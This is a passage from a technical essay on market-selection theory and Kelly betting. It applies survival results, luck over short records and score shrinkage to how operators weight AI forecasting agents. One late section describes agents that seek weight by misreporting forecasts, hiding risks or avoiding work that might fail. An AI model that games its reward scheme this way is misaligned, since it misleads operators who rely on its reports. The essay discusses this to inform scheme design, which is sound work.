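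Under these premises, an agent survives only if no other agent has a higher survival index. Agent i's index is

sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the agent's beliefs. If an event has a true chance of q and the agent believes pᵢ, then

Dᵢ = q ln(q/pᵢ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − pᵢ))

The derivation starts from the fact that trade in a complete market leaves no way to make one agent better off, by its own beliefs, without making another worse off. For every history of outcomes, the quantity

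λᵢ × βᵢᵗ × uᵢ′(cᵢ) × (the probability agent i gave to that history)

must therefore be the same for all agents. The number λᵢ is constant and depends on the agent's initial wealth, and uᵢ′ is its marginal utility. Dividing the expression for agent j by the one for agent i, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

(1/t) ln(uᵢ′(cᵢ)/uⱼ′(cⱼ)) = (1/t) ln(λⱼ/λᵢ) + ln βⱼ − ln βᵢ + (1/t) ln(j's probability/i's probability)

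As t grows, the term with λ shrinks to zero, and by the law of large numbers the last term approaches Dᵢ − Dⱼ. The right-hand side therefore approaches sⱼ − sᵢ. If agent j has the higher index, agent i's marginal utility becomes infinitely large relative to agent j's. Agent j can never consume more than the total supply, so its marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Agent i's marginal utility must then rise without limit, so its consumption shrinks to zero.

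The utility functions appear only on the left-hand side, so they determine how much consumption must fall to produce a given rise in marginal utility, but not whether marginal utility rises. If both agents have the same constant γ, for example, the ratio of their consumption changes 1/γ times as fast as it would with logarithmic utility. Selection therefore takes longer among very cautious agents, but the same agent wins.

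### Why saving has to respond to beliefs

Optimal saving can reverse the advantage that overconfidence gives to cautious investors. Blume and Easley work out how an agent with constant γ would bet and save in their coin example. An agent that believes heads has probability p splits its savings between heads and tails in proportion to p^(1/γ) and (1 − p)^(1/γ). After spending and betting, its balance is multiplied by (2βp)^(1/γ) on heads and (2β(1 − p))^(1/γ) on tails. The table applies these formulas to two agents with γ = 4 and β = 0.99 when the true chance of heads is 0.6. The net bet is the amount on heads minus the amount on tails.

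| | Believes 0.6 | Believes 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Net bet, as a share of savings | 5% | 17% |
| Average log growth from betting, per round | +0.009 | +0.020 |
| Share of balance spent each round | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Average log growth after spending | +0.003 | −0.024 |

The overconfident agent's bets are close to the Kelly amount of 20%, so they do better than the accurate agent's. But because it expects high returns, it also spends a larger share of its balance, which more than cancels the gain. If both agents spent the same share, the overconfident one would win. Sandroni's result therefore depends on agents using their beliefs to decide both how much to spend and how to bet.

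### Patience can beat accuracy

The index adds patience and accuracy, so an agent can make up for bad forecasts by spending slowly. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5. One agent knows this and has a discount factor of 0.98. Another believes the chance is 0.57 and has a discount factor of 0.99.

| Agent | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, less patient | −0.02020 | 0 | −0.02020 |
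| Inaccurate, more patient | −0.01005 | 0.00990 | −0.01995 |

The inaccurate agent has the higher index, so the accurate one vanishes and, if the total supply is constant, the price converges to 0.57. With logarithmic utility, each agent spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth per round, so the accurate agent spends 2% and the other 1%. The accurate agent's extra spending slightly outweighs its gains from better bets.

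However, the indices differ by only 0.000255, so in a typical run the patient agent's relative wealth takes about 9,000 rounds to grow tenfold. Because luck moves the log of relative wealth by about 0.14 each round, the patient agent would need about 800,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead. The theorem identifies the eventual winner but is little help in predicting who holds the wealth after a few hundred rounds.

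An accurate agent can also tie with inaccurate ones. With a discount factor of about 0.98025, it would have the same index as two agents with discount factors of 0.99, one believing the probability is 0.43 and the other 0.57. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the price then never settles and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to each of the two wrong beliefs. The accurate agent technically survives, but the fraction of rounds in which it consumes any noticeable share shrinks to zero. With four or more possible outcomes, a tied agent whose beliefs lie in the middle of the surviving group disappears altogether, even if it is exactly right.

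Small differences in learning also affect who survives. Blume and Easley find that among equally patient Bayesian agents that could all learn the truth, those with fewer parameters to estimate drive out the rest. Each additional parameter adds about ½ ln t to an agent's cumulative log loss after t periods. If two agents have logarithmic utility and one has two more parameters to estimate, its wealth relative to the other's falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, even though both agents' forecasts converge to the truth.

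### Accurate agents that bet too much

Blume and Easley's earlier paper, *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), covered traders who all save by the same rule, so spending cannot offset their bets. As Sandroni summarises it, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If no trader does this, the winners need not be the traders with the most accurate predictions.

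An accurate agent can lose in the earlier model, where agents bet at even odds on calls that are right 60% of the time. In the table, every agent keeps all its winnings. "Acts on" is the belief that would make an agent's bet the Kelly bet.

| Agent's belief | Bet | Acts on | Average log growth per round | Median balance after 300 rounds, from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.60 | +0.020 | about 42,000 |
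| 0.55 | 10% | 0.55 | +0.015 | about 9,100 |
| 0.50 | Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 0.70 | −0.002 | 48 |

The agent in the last row has exactly the right belief, yet it ends up with less than an agent that believes 0.55, and even less than one that never bets. Because it bets 40%, its wealth grows as slowly as that of a Kelly bettor who wrongly believes 0.7. Under fixed saving, wealth goes to the agent whose bets imply the forecast closest to the truth in relative entropy. An agent's actual belief affects its wealth only through its bets. An accurate agent that bets too much can therefore lose to a moderately inaccurate one, and a distorted forecast can help an agent if it offsets a poor choice of bet size.

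LeBaron (2007), in *Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts*, found such distortions in simulations calibrated to the stock market. Prices followed a fixed random process, and simulated investors used different rules to forecast weekly returns. When all of them had logarithmic utility, wealth moved to the best forecasting rule. With other utility functions, it moved to rules far from the best. Wealth also moved slowly. In a simpler simulation without forecasting, LeBaron compared investors with γ at 0.5, 1 and 2. The logarithmic investors (γ = 1) eventually won, but no clear gap opened until 30 to 40 simulated years, or roughly 1,500 to 2,000 weekly rounds. After 500 years, their share of wealth still varied widely from run to run.

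### Growing economies

If the total supply can grow without limit, the survival index again depends on the utility function. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, analyses investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. His index combines accuracy, patience and relative risk aversion, and the investor with the lowest value survives. If investors have identical preferences, those with wrong beliefs still cannot survive in the limit, though his calibrations show that selection is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs remain far from the truth can dominate the market.

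Blume and Easley derive a similar index for agents with constant but different values of γ. Keeping their convention that the highest index wins, and letting g be the growth rate of the total supply, the index is

ln βᵢ − Dᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)g

Suppose the supply grows by 2% a round, both agents have a discount factor of 0.99 and the event's true chance is again 0.5. An accurate agent with a γ of 2 has an index of −0.030. An agent that believes the chance is 0.57 and has a γ of 1.4 has a higher index, −0.028, so it takes over. At this growth rate, a difference of about 0.5 in γ cancels the difference in accuracy.

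The growing economy favours willingness to postpone consumption here, rather than risk-taking itself. Standard utility functions tie the two together because γ measures both an agent's aversion to risk and how strongly it prefers to keep its consumption even over time. Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation would apply in an economy with no uncertainty. In a growing economy, an agent with a high γ wants to consume some of its future wealth now, so it saves less. If the total supply were shrinking, a high γ would be an advantage.

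Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) show in *Market Selection* how far the original result extends when two agents share a utility function and differ only in their beliefs. If the agents' beliefs keep diverging, the one with worse forecasts dies out whenever total supply or relative risk aversion is bounded. If both are unbounded, the outcome depends on whether risk aversion grows fast enough relative to the divergence in beliefs.

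In one of their examples, the economy grows steadily and one agent's growth forecasts are always off by the same amount. Relative risk aversion is (1 + c)^a, where c is consumption. The inaccurate agent dies out if the exponent a is zero or negative, but survives if a is positive, however small. The usual assumption of constant relative risk aversion is the boundary case, a = 0. In another example, the inaccurate agent's share of consumption approaches one half, because the accurate agent becomes more averse to risk as it gets ahead, which lets the other catch up.

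Kogan and colleagues also show that an agent can influence prices without surviving. In an economy they construct, the inaccurate agent's share of consumption shrinks to zero but fluctuates enough to keep affecting prices. This happens because the other agent is so averse to risk that even small changes in its own consumption matter.

### Disagreements that nobody can bet on

An accurate agent profits from others' mistakes only if it can bet against them. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that always doubles in value. One buyer knows this, while another expects it to triple. Both start with the same wealth, receive no further income and have a γ of 0.5. The accurate buyer then saves 25% of its wealth each round, and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's rises by 50% each round. After ten rounds,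 the accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to under 2%.

The accurate buyer cannot exploit the optimist's mistake. In a more complicated version of the example, Blume and Easley found that adding the missing contracts reverses the outcome, and the agent with wrong beliefs vanishes.

Risk preferences affect survival here by changing how much an agent saves. With γ below 1, an agent that expects higher returns saves more, so optimism helps it survive. With γ above 1, it saves less, as the overconfident agent in the coin example did. With logarithmic utility, its expectations don't affect its saving rate. Blume and Easley also describe a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky asset. In that model, the market can drive out an accurate and patient trader, and beliefs don't determine which trader disappears.

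### New agents and imitation

The survival theorems assume a fixed group of agents and an infinite time horizon. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which agents are occasionally replaced by newcomers, who hold random initial beliefs and ignore everything that happened before they arrived. The true probability of the event they bet on equals the agents' average belief. The wealth-weighted market price can differ from that probability, and agents who happen to be on the right side of the difference earn higher returns for a while.

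In a version with 500,000 agents who live forever, almost all disagreement disappears within about 75 rounds, although the belief they agree on differs from run to run. With turnover and a learning rule that gives more weight to recent events, agents disagree forever. Successful bold bets make a few of them very rich, and their influence on the price keeps it from ever revealing the true probability. Bouchaud and Farmer conclude that such a market doesn't favour accurate agents. Their result combines turnover with an event that depends on opinion, so it doesn't show that turnover would have the same effect on bets about independent facts.

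Newcomers may also copy existing strategies, and the outcome then depends on how they judge success. In a model by De Long and colleagues, a few investors in each generation switch to whichever strategy had the higher recent return. If noise traders start above a certain share of the population, they create so much price risk that others hesitate to bet against them, and they tend to take over. If they start below that share, they tend to die out. When dividends are also uncertain and imitation is slow, noise traders keep a positive average share in the long run. But if newcomers copy the strategy that produced higher utility, which takes risk into account, noise traders' influence always declines over time.

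### What the premises would mean for AI agents

Economists built these models for traders who consume part of their wealth, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The premise about saving probably matters most. The LLM agents described earlier that start with $100 each have nothing to spend their winnings on, so they all save everything. They therefore fall under the 1992 result for fixed saving, in which the size of bets helps decide who wins. Nothing corrects for overconfidence as spending does in Sandroni's model. A designer could avoid this by fixing the bet sizes or using the score-based weights described earlier.

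Some schemes do let agents spend credit or let their backers withdraw it. Differences in withdrawal rates then act like differences in patience. In the even-odds model, an accurate Kelly bettor whose backer withdraws 1% of the balance each round grows by 0.010 a round, compared with 0.015 for an agent that believes the probability is 0.55 and withdraws nothing. Any withdrawal above about 0.5% a round cancels the accurate agent's advantage. Charging agents for computation or data could have the same effect, since an agent that spends its balance on better information may lose weight to one that doesn't. Backers who want income create a further problem. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner that firms which maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while other policies give a positive chance of surviving indefinitely.

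Complete markets require that agents can bet for or against every outcome they disagree about. Many reward schemes are probably incomplete. If agents can fund a proposal or bid for a task but cannot bet that it will fail, an agent that correctly expects failure can only stay out. It keeps its balance but gains nothing from being right, and an agent that backed the proposal or task loses credit only if the scheme penalises failure.

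A cap on total credit matters when agents bet a different fraction of their balances as they grow richer. If every agent always bets the same fraction, an operator can issue new credit in proportion to balances without changing anyone's weight. But suppose a scheme limits each bet to 10 credits. An accurate agent with a large balance soon reaches the limit and then gains a roughly constant amount per round, while smaller agents can still compound their gains. The limit slows the leader's growth, much as rising risk aversion does in the examples of Kogan and colleagues.

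Turnover limits how long selection has to work. If operators replace a model every few months and its successor starts with a fresh balance, records may be too short to show small differences in accuracy. If the true probability is 0.5 in each round, a Kelly bettor who knows this needs about 550 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of an equally patient Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 0.57. After 100 rounds, the chance of being ahead is only 76%. An operator can avoid this delay by giving a new model its predecessor's balance, but the new model then receives weight for forecasts that another model made.

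## Luck and bold betting over a short record

The survival theorems apply to a fixed group of agents as the number of rounds grows without limit. Many real systems instead have thousands of agents and a few dozen rounds each. The richest agents may then be the ones that took the largest risks and happened to win.

Abram Demski's *Weird Things About Money*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, prompted an exchange about this. Demski first raises the objection that cautious people pay others to insure them, so money should flow to those who maximise their expected money. He answers that Kelly bettors still come to dominate the market, because their wealth has the highest long-run growth rate. Bettors who maximise expected money still have the most money on average, but that average comes from winning streaks that become less and less probable.

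A commenter replied that the claim depends on what "dominate" means. Kelly betting wins for any fixed number of bettors if the game lasts long enough, while betting everything wins for any fixed length of game if there are enough bettors. Both statements are true because the first takes the number of rounds to infinity and the second takes the number of bettors, much as in Blume and Easley's comparison of finite and infinite groups. When Demski asked which limit was right, the commenter thought people were still too confused to say. An operator doesn't need to choose between the limits, since the numbers of agents and rounds in a real system are finite and usually known.

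### A thousand agents that bet everything

In the earlier model of even-odds bets, an informed agent calls 60% of events correctly. Suppose that in every round 1,000 informed agents bet the Kelly fraction, 20%, while another 1,000 bet everything. Each agent starts with one unit and bets on its own separate events, and the system's operator takes the other side of every bet.

An all-in agent doubles its balance with each win and has nothing after its first loss. It survives ten rounds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so about six of the 1,000 remain, with 1,024 units each. A Kelly agent's balance grows by 4% a round on average, which gives the whole Kelly group about 1,480 units. The six survivors therefore hold about 81% of all wealth.

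| Rounds | All-in agents expected to remain | Chance that at least one remains | Balance of each survivor | Kelly group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | almost 100% | 32 | 1,217 |
| 10 | 6 | 99.8% | 1,024 | 1,480 |
| 15 | 0.47 | 38% | 32,768 | 1,801 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 3.6% | about 1 million | 2,191 |
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | about 1 billion | 3,243 |

By round 30, almost certainly no all-in agent is left and the Kelly group holds all the units. The all-in group's average across all possible runs is still 73 times the Kelly group's, because in roughly one run in 4,500 an all-in agent survives and holds a billion units.

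The crossover between the two regimes is easy to derive. If N agents each win a round with probability p, the expected number still solvent after T rounds is N × pᵀ. This equals one when

T = ln N / ln(1/p)

For 1,000 agents and p = 0.6, that is 6.91/0.511, or about 13.5 rounds. The all-in group almost certainly has survivors well before this point and almost certainly has none well after it. The crossover is proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents, so a million agents would only double it to 27 rounds. A group would need about 4.5 million members to expect one survivor after 30 rounds and about 10²² after 100, so population size, which matters a great deal over ten rounds, hardly matters over several hundred.

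This can happen even if the bold agents know nothing. If the all-in group were 1,000 coin-flippers, which are right half the time, each would survive ten rounds with probability 1/1,024, and there is about a 62% chance that at least one would. A single survivor would have 1,024 units, about 41% of all wealth, and the Kelly group would have 1,480 in total. No Kelly agent could have more than 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, units by then, so in most runs the richest agent would be a coin-flipper.

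Such an agent can make a combined forecast much worse. Suppose the next event has a 60% chance of happening, and all the Kelly agents report 60%. The surviving coin-flipper reports either 0% or 100%, as its bets imply. Because its report carries 41% of the weight, the combined forecast is equally likely to be 35% or 76%, and the 35% forecast wrongly implies that the event probably won't happen. The coin-flipper will probably be broke within a round or two, but the operator may have acted on the forecast by then.

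A winning streak is still some evidence of skill. An informed agent that wins 60% of its bets is about six times (1.2¹⁰) as likely as a coin-flipper to win ten in a row. But if only one in ten all-in agents is informed, most of those with a perfect record after ten bets will be coin-flippers.

A group can also outperform its typical member when its agents bet less than everything. After 50 rounds, the median agent that bets 40% each time has 0.88 units, while the median Kelly agent has 2.74. But the expected total for 1,000 agents that bet 40% is about 46,900 units, compared with 7,100 for 1,000 Kelly agents. Most of the 40% group's expected total comes from agents that win about 78% of their calls, and a group of 1,000 should contain at least one such agent until about round 75. Agents that overbet moderately can therefore dominate the weights for several times as long as agents that bet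 everything.

### Whether the mean or the median matters

Ranking bets by mean balance gives a different result from ranking them by median balance. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the expected balance of an all-in bettor after n rounds as (2p)ⁿ times the starting balance, which is 1.2ⁿ times in the example. The expected logarithm of the balance is minus infinity, because a single loss reduces the balance to zero, and the median balance is zero from the second round on. Whether Kelly betting is better therefore seems to depend on the reasons for caring about the median or the logarithm.

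The LessWrong user SimonM argued in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that Kelly betting is about repeated bets. Demski responded with *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. Demski thinks that nearly every good argument for the Kelly rule depends somewhere on the assumption that the value of money to the bettor is logarithmic.

Repetition alone doesn't justify the rule. If bets are independent, the expected final balance is the product of the expected multipliers for each round, so the bet that maximises expected money in one round also maximises it over a thousand. In the example, that bet is the whole balance. People who find this reckless value the millionth dollar less than the first, and logarithmic utility is one way to describe that preference.

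SimonM's side can answer that Kelly betting maximises the typical result. Demski illustrates this with a player who starts with $100 and bets on 100 flips of a fair coin that pays back three times the stake on heads. Betting half the balance doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so 50 heads leave the player with $100. The Kelly bet is a quarter of the balance, and 50 heads turn the $100 into about $36,000. But betting half has the higher mean, about $490 billion compared with $13 million for Kelly betting. Results slightly above and below 50 heads raise the mean for betting half, because 51 heads leave $400 and 49 leave $25, which average well over $100.

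Demski objects that the median is a poor guide in general, since a plan with a 49% chance of disaster can have an excellent median. Aiming at a lower point, such as the worst 2% of results, has the opposite fault because it ignores all better results. He is also unpersuaded by the physicist Ole Peters, co-author of the coin game described earlier, who recommends averaging over time instead of over possible histories. Peters has to pick a quantity to average, and Demski finds his choice, the growth ratio, ad hoc and suspiciously close to taking a logarithm without a reason.

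Having many bets ahead doesn't lead every bettor to act as if they had logarithmic utility and follow the Kelly rule. The economist Jan Mossin showed that for a family of utility functions that includes power functions, the best policy over many rounds is the same as the best policy for a single round.

Demski accepts the argument about competition, in which SimonM cites a result of Bell and Cover that no other strategy can beat Kelly betting more than half the time. This result needs a qualification for short records. In a single round of the 60% example, an agent that bets 21% on the same event as a Kelly agent finishes slightly ahead 60% of the time. Over many rounds, the Kelly agent gains the advantage.

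Competition is also the argument most relevant to aggregation. The operator has no utility for the agents' balances and needs to know only each agent's share of influence. Unlike an agent's expected balance, that share depends on the rest of the population. With one Kelly agent and one all-in agent, the expected balances after ten rounds are 1.48 and 6.19, but the all-in agent's expected share is about 0.6% because it is nearly always broke. With 1,000 agents of each kind, each agent's expected balance is unchanged, but the all-in group's share is about 81%.

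How much it makes sense to bet also depends on whether winnings can be shared. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a reply to Demski, compares two gamblers. Alice's money grows by 20% a turn and Bob's by about 2%, because only Alice can collect the average return across many stakes. Each all-in agent in the example is in Bob's position or worse, but the group could be in Alice's. If the 1,000 agents divided their money equally after every round, the winners would restore the losers' stakes and the group's wealth would grow by about 20% a round. After 30 rounds the group would have about 237,000 units. Without sharing, it would almost certainly have nothing. A single backer who owned all the accounts and could move money between them would therefore have good reason to bet nearly everything.

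### Shared events and closed markets

The all-in group keeps its lead for ten rounds only because its members win and lose independently. Suppose instead that all the agents bet on the same events and make the same calls, as copies of one model might. The 1,000 all-in agents then win or lose together, and adding more of them doesn't change their chance of going broke. In 99.4% of cases they are all broke after ten rounds, and in the rest they hold about 99.4% of the wealth.

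The chance that at least one agent survives by luck depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes, not on whether they face the same questions. Coin-flippers that guess independently about the same ten events survive at the same rate as coin-flippers that guess about different events. If 1,024 coin-flippers each made a different sequence of yes/no calls about the same ten events, one would be certain to finish with a perfect record.

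The other condition is that money comes in from outside. The agents in the example start with a total of 2,000 units and hold about 7,700 after ten rounds, and the operator pays the difference. In the markets that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied, betting only moves wealth among the participants, so a group with 2,000 units in total could not include six agents with 1,024 each.

In such a market the conflict between mean and median also disappears for a Kelly bettor that knows the true chances. If an event has a true chance of q and a price of m, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/m with probability q and by (1 − q)/(1 − m) with probability 1 − q. The expected multiplier is

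q²/m + (1 − q)²/(1 − m) = 1 + (q − m)²/(m(1 − m))

which is never below 1. Total wealth is constant, so this is also the expected change in the bettor's weight. The other agents, taken together, can't gain expected weight at its expense, however boldly they bet.

In a hypothetical market, half of the wealth belongs to Kelly bettors who know that an event has a 60% chance, and half to agents that stake everything on the event. The all-in agents bet as if they were certain, so the price is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. At that price the Kelly bettors bet against the event. If it happens, the all-in group's share of wealth rises from 50% to 62.5%, and if it doesn't, the share falls to zero. The group's expected share therefore drops to 37.5%, because its large bets have pushed the price well above the event's probability.

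Many credit schemes for AI agents probably resemble the first model more than this one. When an operator rewards each successful result with newly issued credit, the reward comes from outside the group, and an agent that stakes its whole balance on a task doesn't raise the task's price.

### How long a record has to be

Taking bet size out of the weights removes the worst of these effects, but luck also affects accuracy scores. An operator needs about 150 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent calls even-odds events correctly 60% of the time rather than 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the operator needs about 620 calls.

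Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work out the equivalent for Brier scores in their analysis of Foresight Arena. If the market price is b, the agent's forecast is p, and X is 1 or 0 according to the outcome, the agent's advantage on one question is

(b − X)² − (p − X)² = b² − p² − 2X(b − p)

Only X is random, and its variance is q(1 − q) if the true chance is q. The variance of the advantage is therefore 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². An agent that departs further from the price gives more evidence of its skill but also adds more noise. An agent that copies the price always has an advantage of zero, which reveals nothing about its skill.

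With a true chance of one half and a typical gap of 0.15 between forecast and price, the required number of forecasts is about 0.139 divided by the square of the true advantage. An advantage of 0.02 therefore takes about 350 forecasts, as stated earlier. Halving the advantage to 0.01 quadruples the requirement to about 1,400, and an advantage of 0.005 takes more than 5,500. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation of 50 rounds of seven questions each, three agents with a real source of information finished with advantages of 0.003 to 0.005, none statistically significant.

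The fourfold increase depends on the gap staying at 0.15 as the advantage shrinks. If an agent is exactly right whenever it disagrees with the price, its expected advantage is the square of the gap, so a smaller advantage means smaller gaps and less noise. Such an agent needs about 310 forecasts at an advantage of 0.02 and twice as many, about 620, at 0.01. The calculation also treats questions as independent, but ten contracts that all depend on one election provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

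These numbers apply to testing one agent chosen in advance. An operator picking the best of many agents needs a longer record. If 1,000 coin-flippers each make 100 calls, the luckiest will typically get about 66 right, more than the 60 expected from an informed agent. The best coin-flipper's hit rate usually drops below 60% only after about 260 calls. At a 5% risk of false alarm, about 50 of the 1,000 would pass the test.

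An observer may learn even less from a record about an agent's risk appetite. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated agents with different attitudes to risk and had them choose repeatedly between a safe and a risky option. They asked whether an observer could identify, in a reasonable time, the agent with the best long-run growth, since its lead is certain only in the infinite limit. This became harder as the agents grew richer, because those with different preferences ended up making the same choices.

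### When the best record is a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in a 2012 paper that, at the very top, a better record can be a sign of less skill. Denrell explains that where early success makes later success more likely, an extreme record indicates a strong rich-get-richer process rather than exceptional skill. In their model, which had 50 rounds and five million players, the top finishers were about five percentage points less skilled than players who came behind them, The Independent reported. Liu described the top finishers as "still pretty good, but not necessarily the best".

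In a simple example, half of a group of forecasters answer ten unrelated questions, each with an 80% chance of being right. The other half answer ten questions that all depend on the same fact, which each guesses by tossing a coin, so they get either all ten right or none. The chance of a perfect score is about 11% in the first half and 50% in the second, so more than four out of five forecasters with a perfect score were guessing. An operator who ranks by score would put these guessers above everyone with nine right, all of whom belong to the skilled half.

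*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) found a related effect in a model of firms without risk-taking. Each of 50 firms has high skill (1) or low skill (0) with equal probability, and its performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck that never changes. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. When luck follows a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a long-tailed distribution, so that extreme luck is rare but not negligible, the proportion rises at first and then falls back to nearly one half, and firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

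Long survival requires very high performance, and what very high performance implies depends on the kind of luck. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a firm is skilled for each of the two distributions that Denrell and colleagues simulated:

| Performance | Skilled, if luck is normal | Skilled, if luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
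| 100 | practically 100% | 50.5% |

When luck is long-tailed, a performance of 100 is almost equally likely for both types of firm, because one extra unit of skill contributes very little to it.

When Denrell and colleagues redrew each firm's luck every period, selection favored skilled firms under both distributions, because each period was a separate test and passing many of them indicated skill. When luck accumulated over time, the proportion of skilled firms could again fall if the luck was long-tailed and enough firms left each period. A balance that compounds also carries old luck forward, whereas a score on each new, unrelated question does not.

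Some evidence of this comes from outside simulations. Denrell and Christina Fang examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts known for a successful bold call had the worst long-term records. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus was low, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. Liu and Denrell later analysed 6.8 million observations of performance from several fields. Liu says in Warwick Business School's *wbs academics win best paper prize at strategic management society conference* that exceptional performers go on to do worse than the second best, a bigger drop than ordinary regression to the mean would predict.

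People find it hard to allow for luck. Warwick Business School reports that in research by Liu, 58% of observers mistook the most successful performers for the most skilled, despite clear feedback and a reward for accuracy. Liu advises learning from the second best.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

The usual remedy for short records is to move each score part of the way towards the group's average, and further if the record is short. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) sets out the arithmetic for win rates. Over g games between roughly even sides, luck contributes a variance of 0.25/g. If t² is the variance of true ability, the observed variance is t² + 0.25/g. The best linear estimate of an agent's true rate is then

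average + (observed rate − average) × t²/(t² + 0.25/g)

If the agents' true hit rates average 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the last factor becomes g/(g + 100). This has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary calls of average quality to each agent's record.

| Record | Observed rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 right out of 10 | 100% | 54.5% |
| 60 right out of 100 | 60% | 55.0% |
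| 580 right out of 1,000 | 58% | 57.3% |

The records now rank in the reverse order of their observed rates. A perfect run of ten calls gets slightly less weight than 60 correct out of 100, and both get less than a long record at 58%.

However, an exceptional agent's estimate rises slowly under this rule. An agent with a true rate of 70% would on average have an estimate of 60% after 100 calls and 65% after 300. This caution is appropriate if such agents are as rare as the assumed spread implies, but excessive if a new model is far better than its predecessors.

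The operator also has to estimate the spread of true ability, usually by subtracting 0.25/g from the observed variance. With only 20 agents and 100 calls each, that estimate is rough. In the example, a typical error would change the number of imaginary calls from 100 to somewhere between about 60 and 280.

Shrinkage does not solve the problem that Denrell and Liu identified. The formula moves all records of the same length by the same proportion, so it never changes their order. In the ten-question example, the guessers with perfect scores would still rank above the skilled forecasters with nine right. To correct that, the operator would have to notice that the guessers' ten questions depended on a single fact and count them as one question.

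The result also depends on whether the operator shrinks balances or hit rates. Shrinking balances leaves the all-in agents with 1,024 units far ahead of every Kelly agent, because their lead comes from the size of their bets. If the operator shrinks hit rates instead, those agents get an estimated hit rate of 54.5%, despite being right on all ten calls.

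## Agents that seek weight

The agents in the earlier sections reported what they believed and bet by fixed rules, so the bold bettors that ended up with too much weight got it by luck. An agent that wants weight can seek it deliberately by shading its forecasts away from what it believes, taking risks that its record won't show, or turning down work that might go badly. Which of these tactics works depends on how the operator turns results into weight.

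### Contests for the top score

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for a forecaster who wants a high expected score, but a forecaster who wants the highest score in the group can sometimes gain by misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes it is 0.9, and the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 0.91 and the other stays honest, the first wins if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

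This exaggeration worsens the first forecaster's expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.172. If the operator pays 1 minus the Brier score, plus a bonus for coming first, a bonus of just over 0.02 makes the exaggeration worthwhile. Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of combined reward in 2007. According to a summary by Witkowski and colleagues, forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

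The second forecaster can respond by going above 0.91, and the first can go higher again. This ends when both report 1 and a coin toss decides the winner, because reporting less than 1 would then cut the first forecaster's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. By that point, the average of the two forecasts has risen from 0.85 to 1.

In a contest among three forecasters, an honest one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses, although she is the best forecaster. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time.

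Andrew Landgraf used similar reasoning to win a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results. He told Kaggle, the machine-learning site that ran the contest, that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration can improve the combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which forecasters share some information and hold some privately. In that model, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones, probably because simple averaging gives too little weight to each forecaster's private information and exaggeration offsets this. But an operator can instead average honest forecasts and then push the result away from 0.5. Witkowski and colleagues report that methods of this kind consistently beat simple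 averaging in practice.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

A contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule cannot always make honesty strictly the best choice. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by showing that such a contest has finitely many possible results while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

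1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average R of the others)

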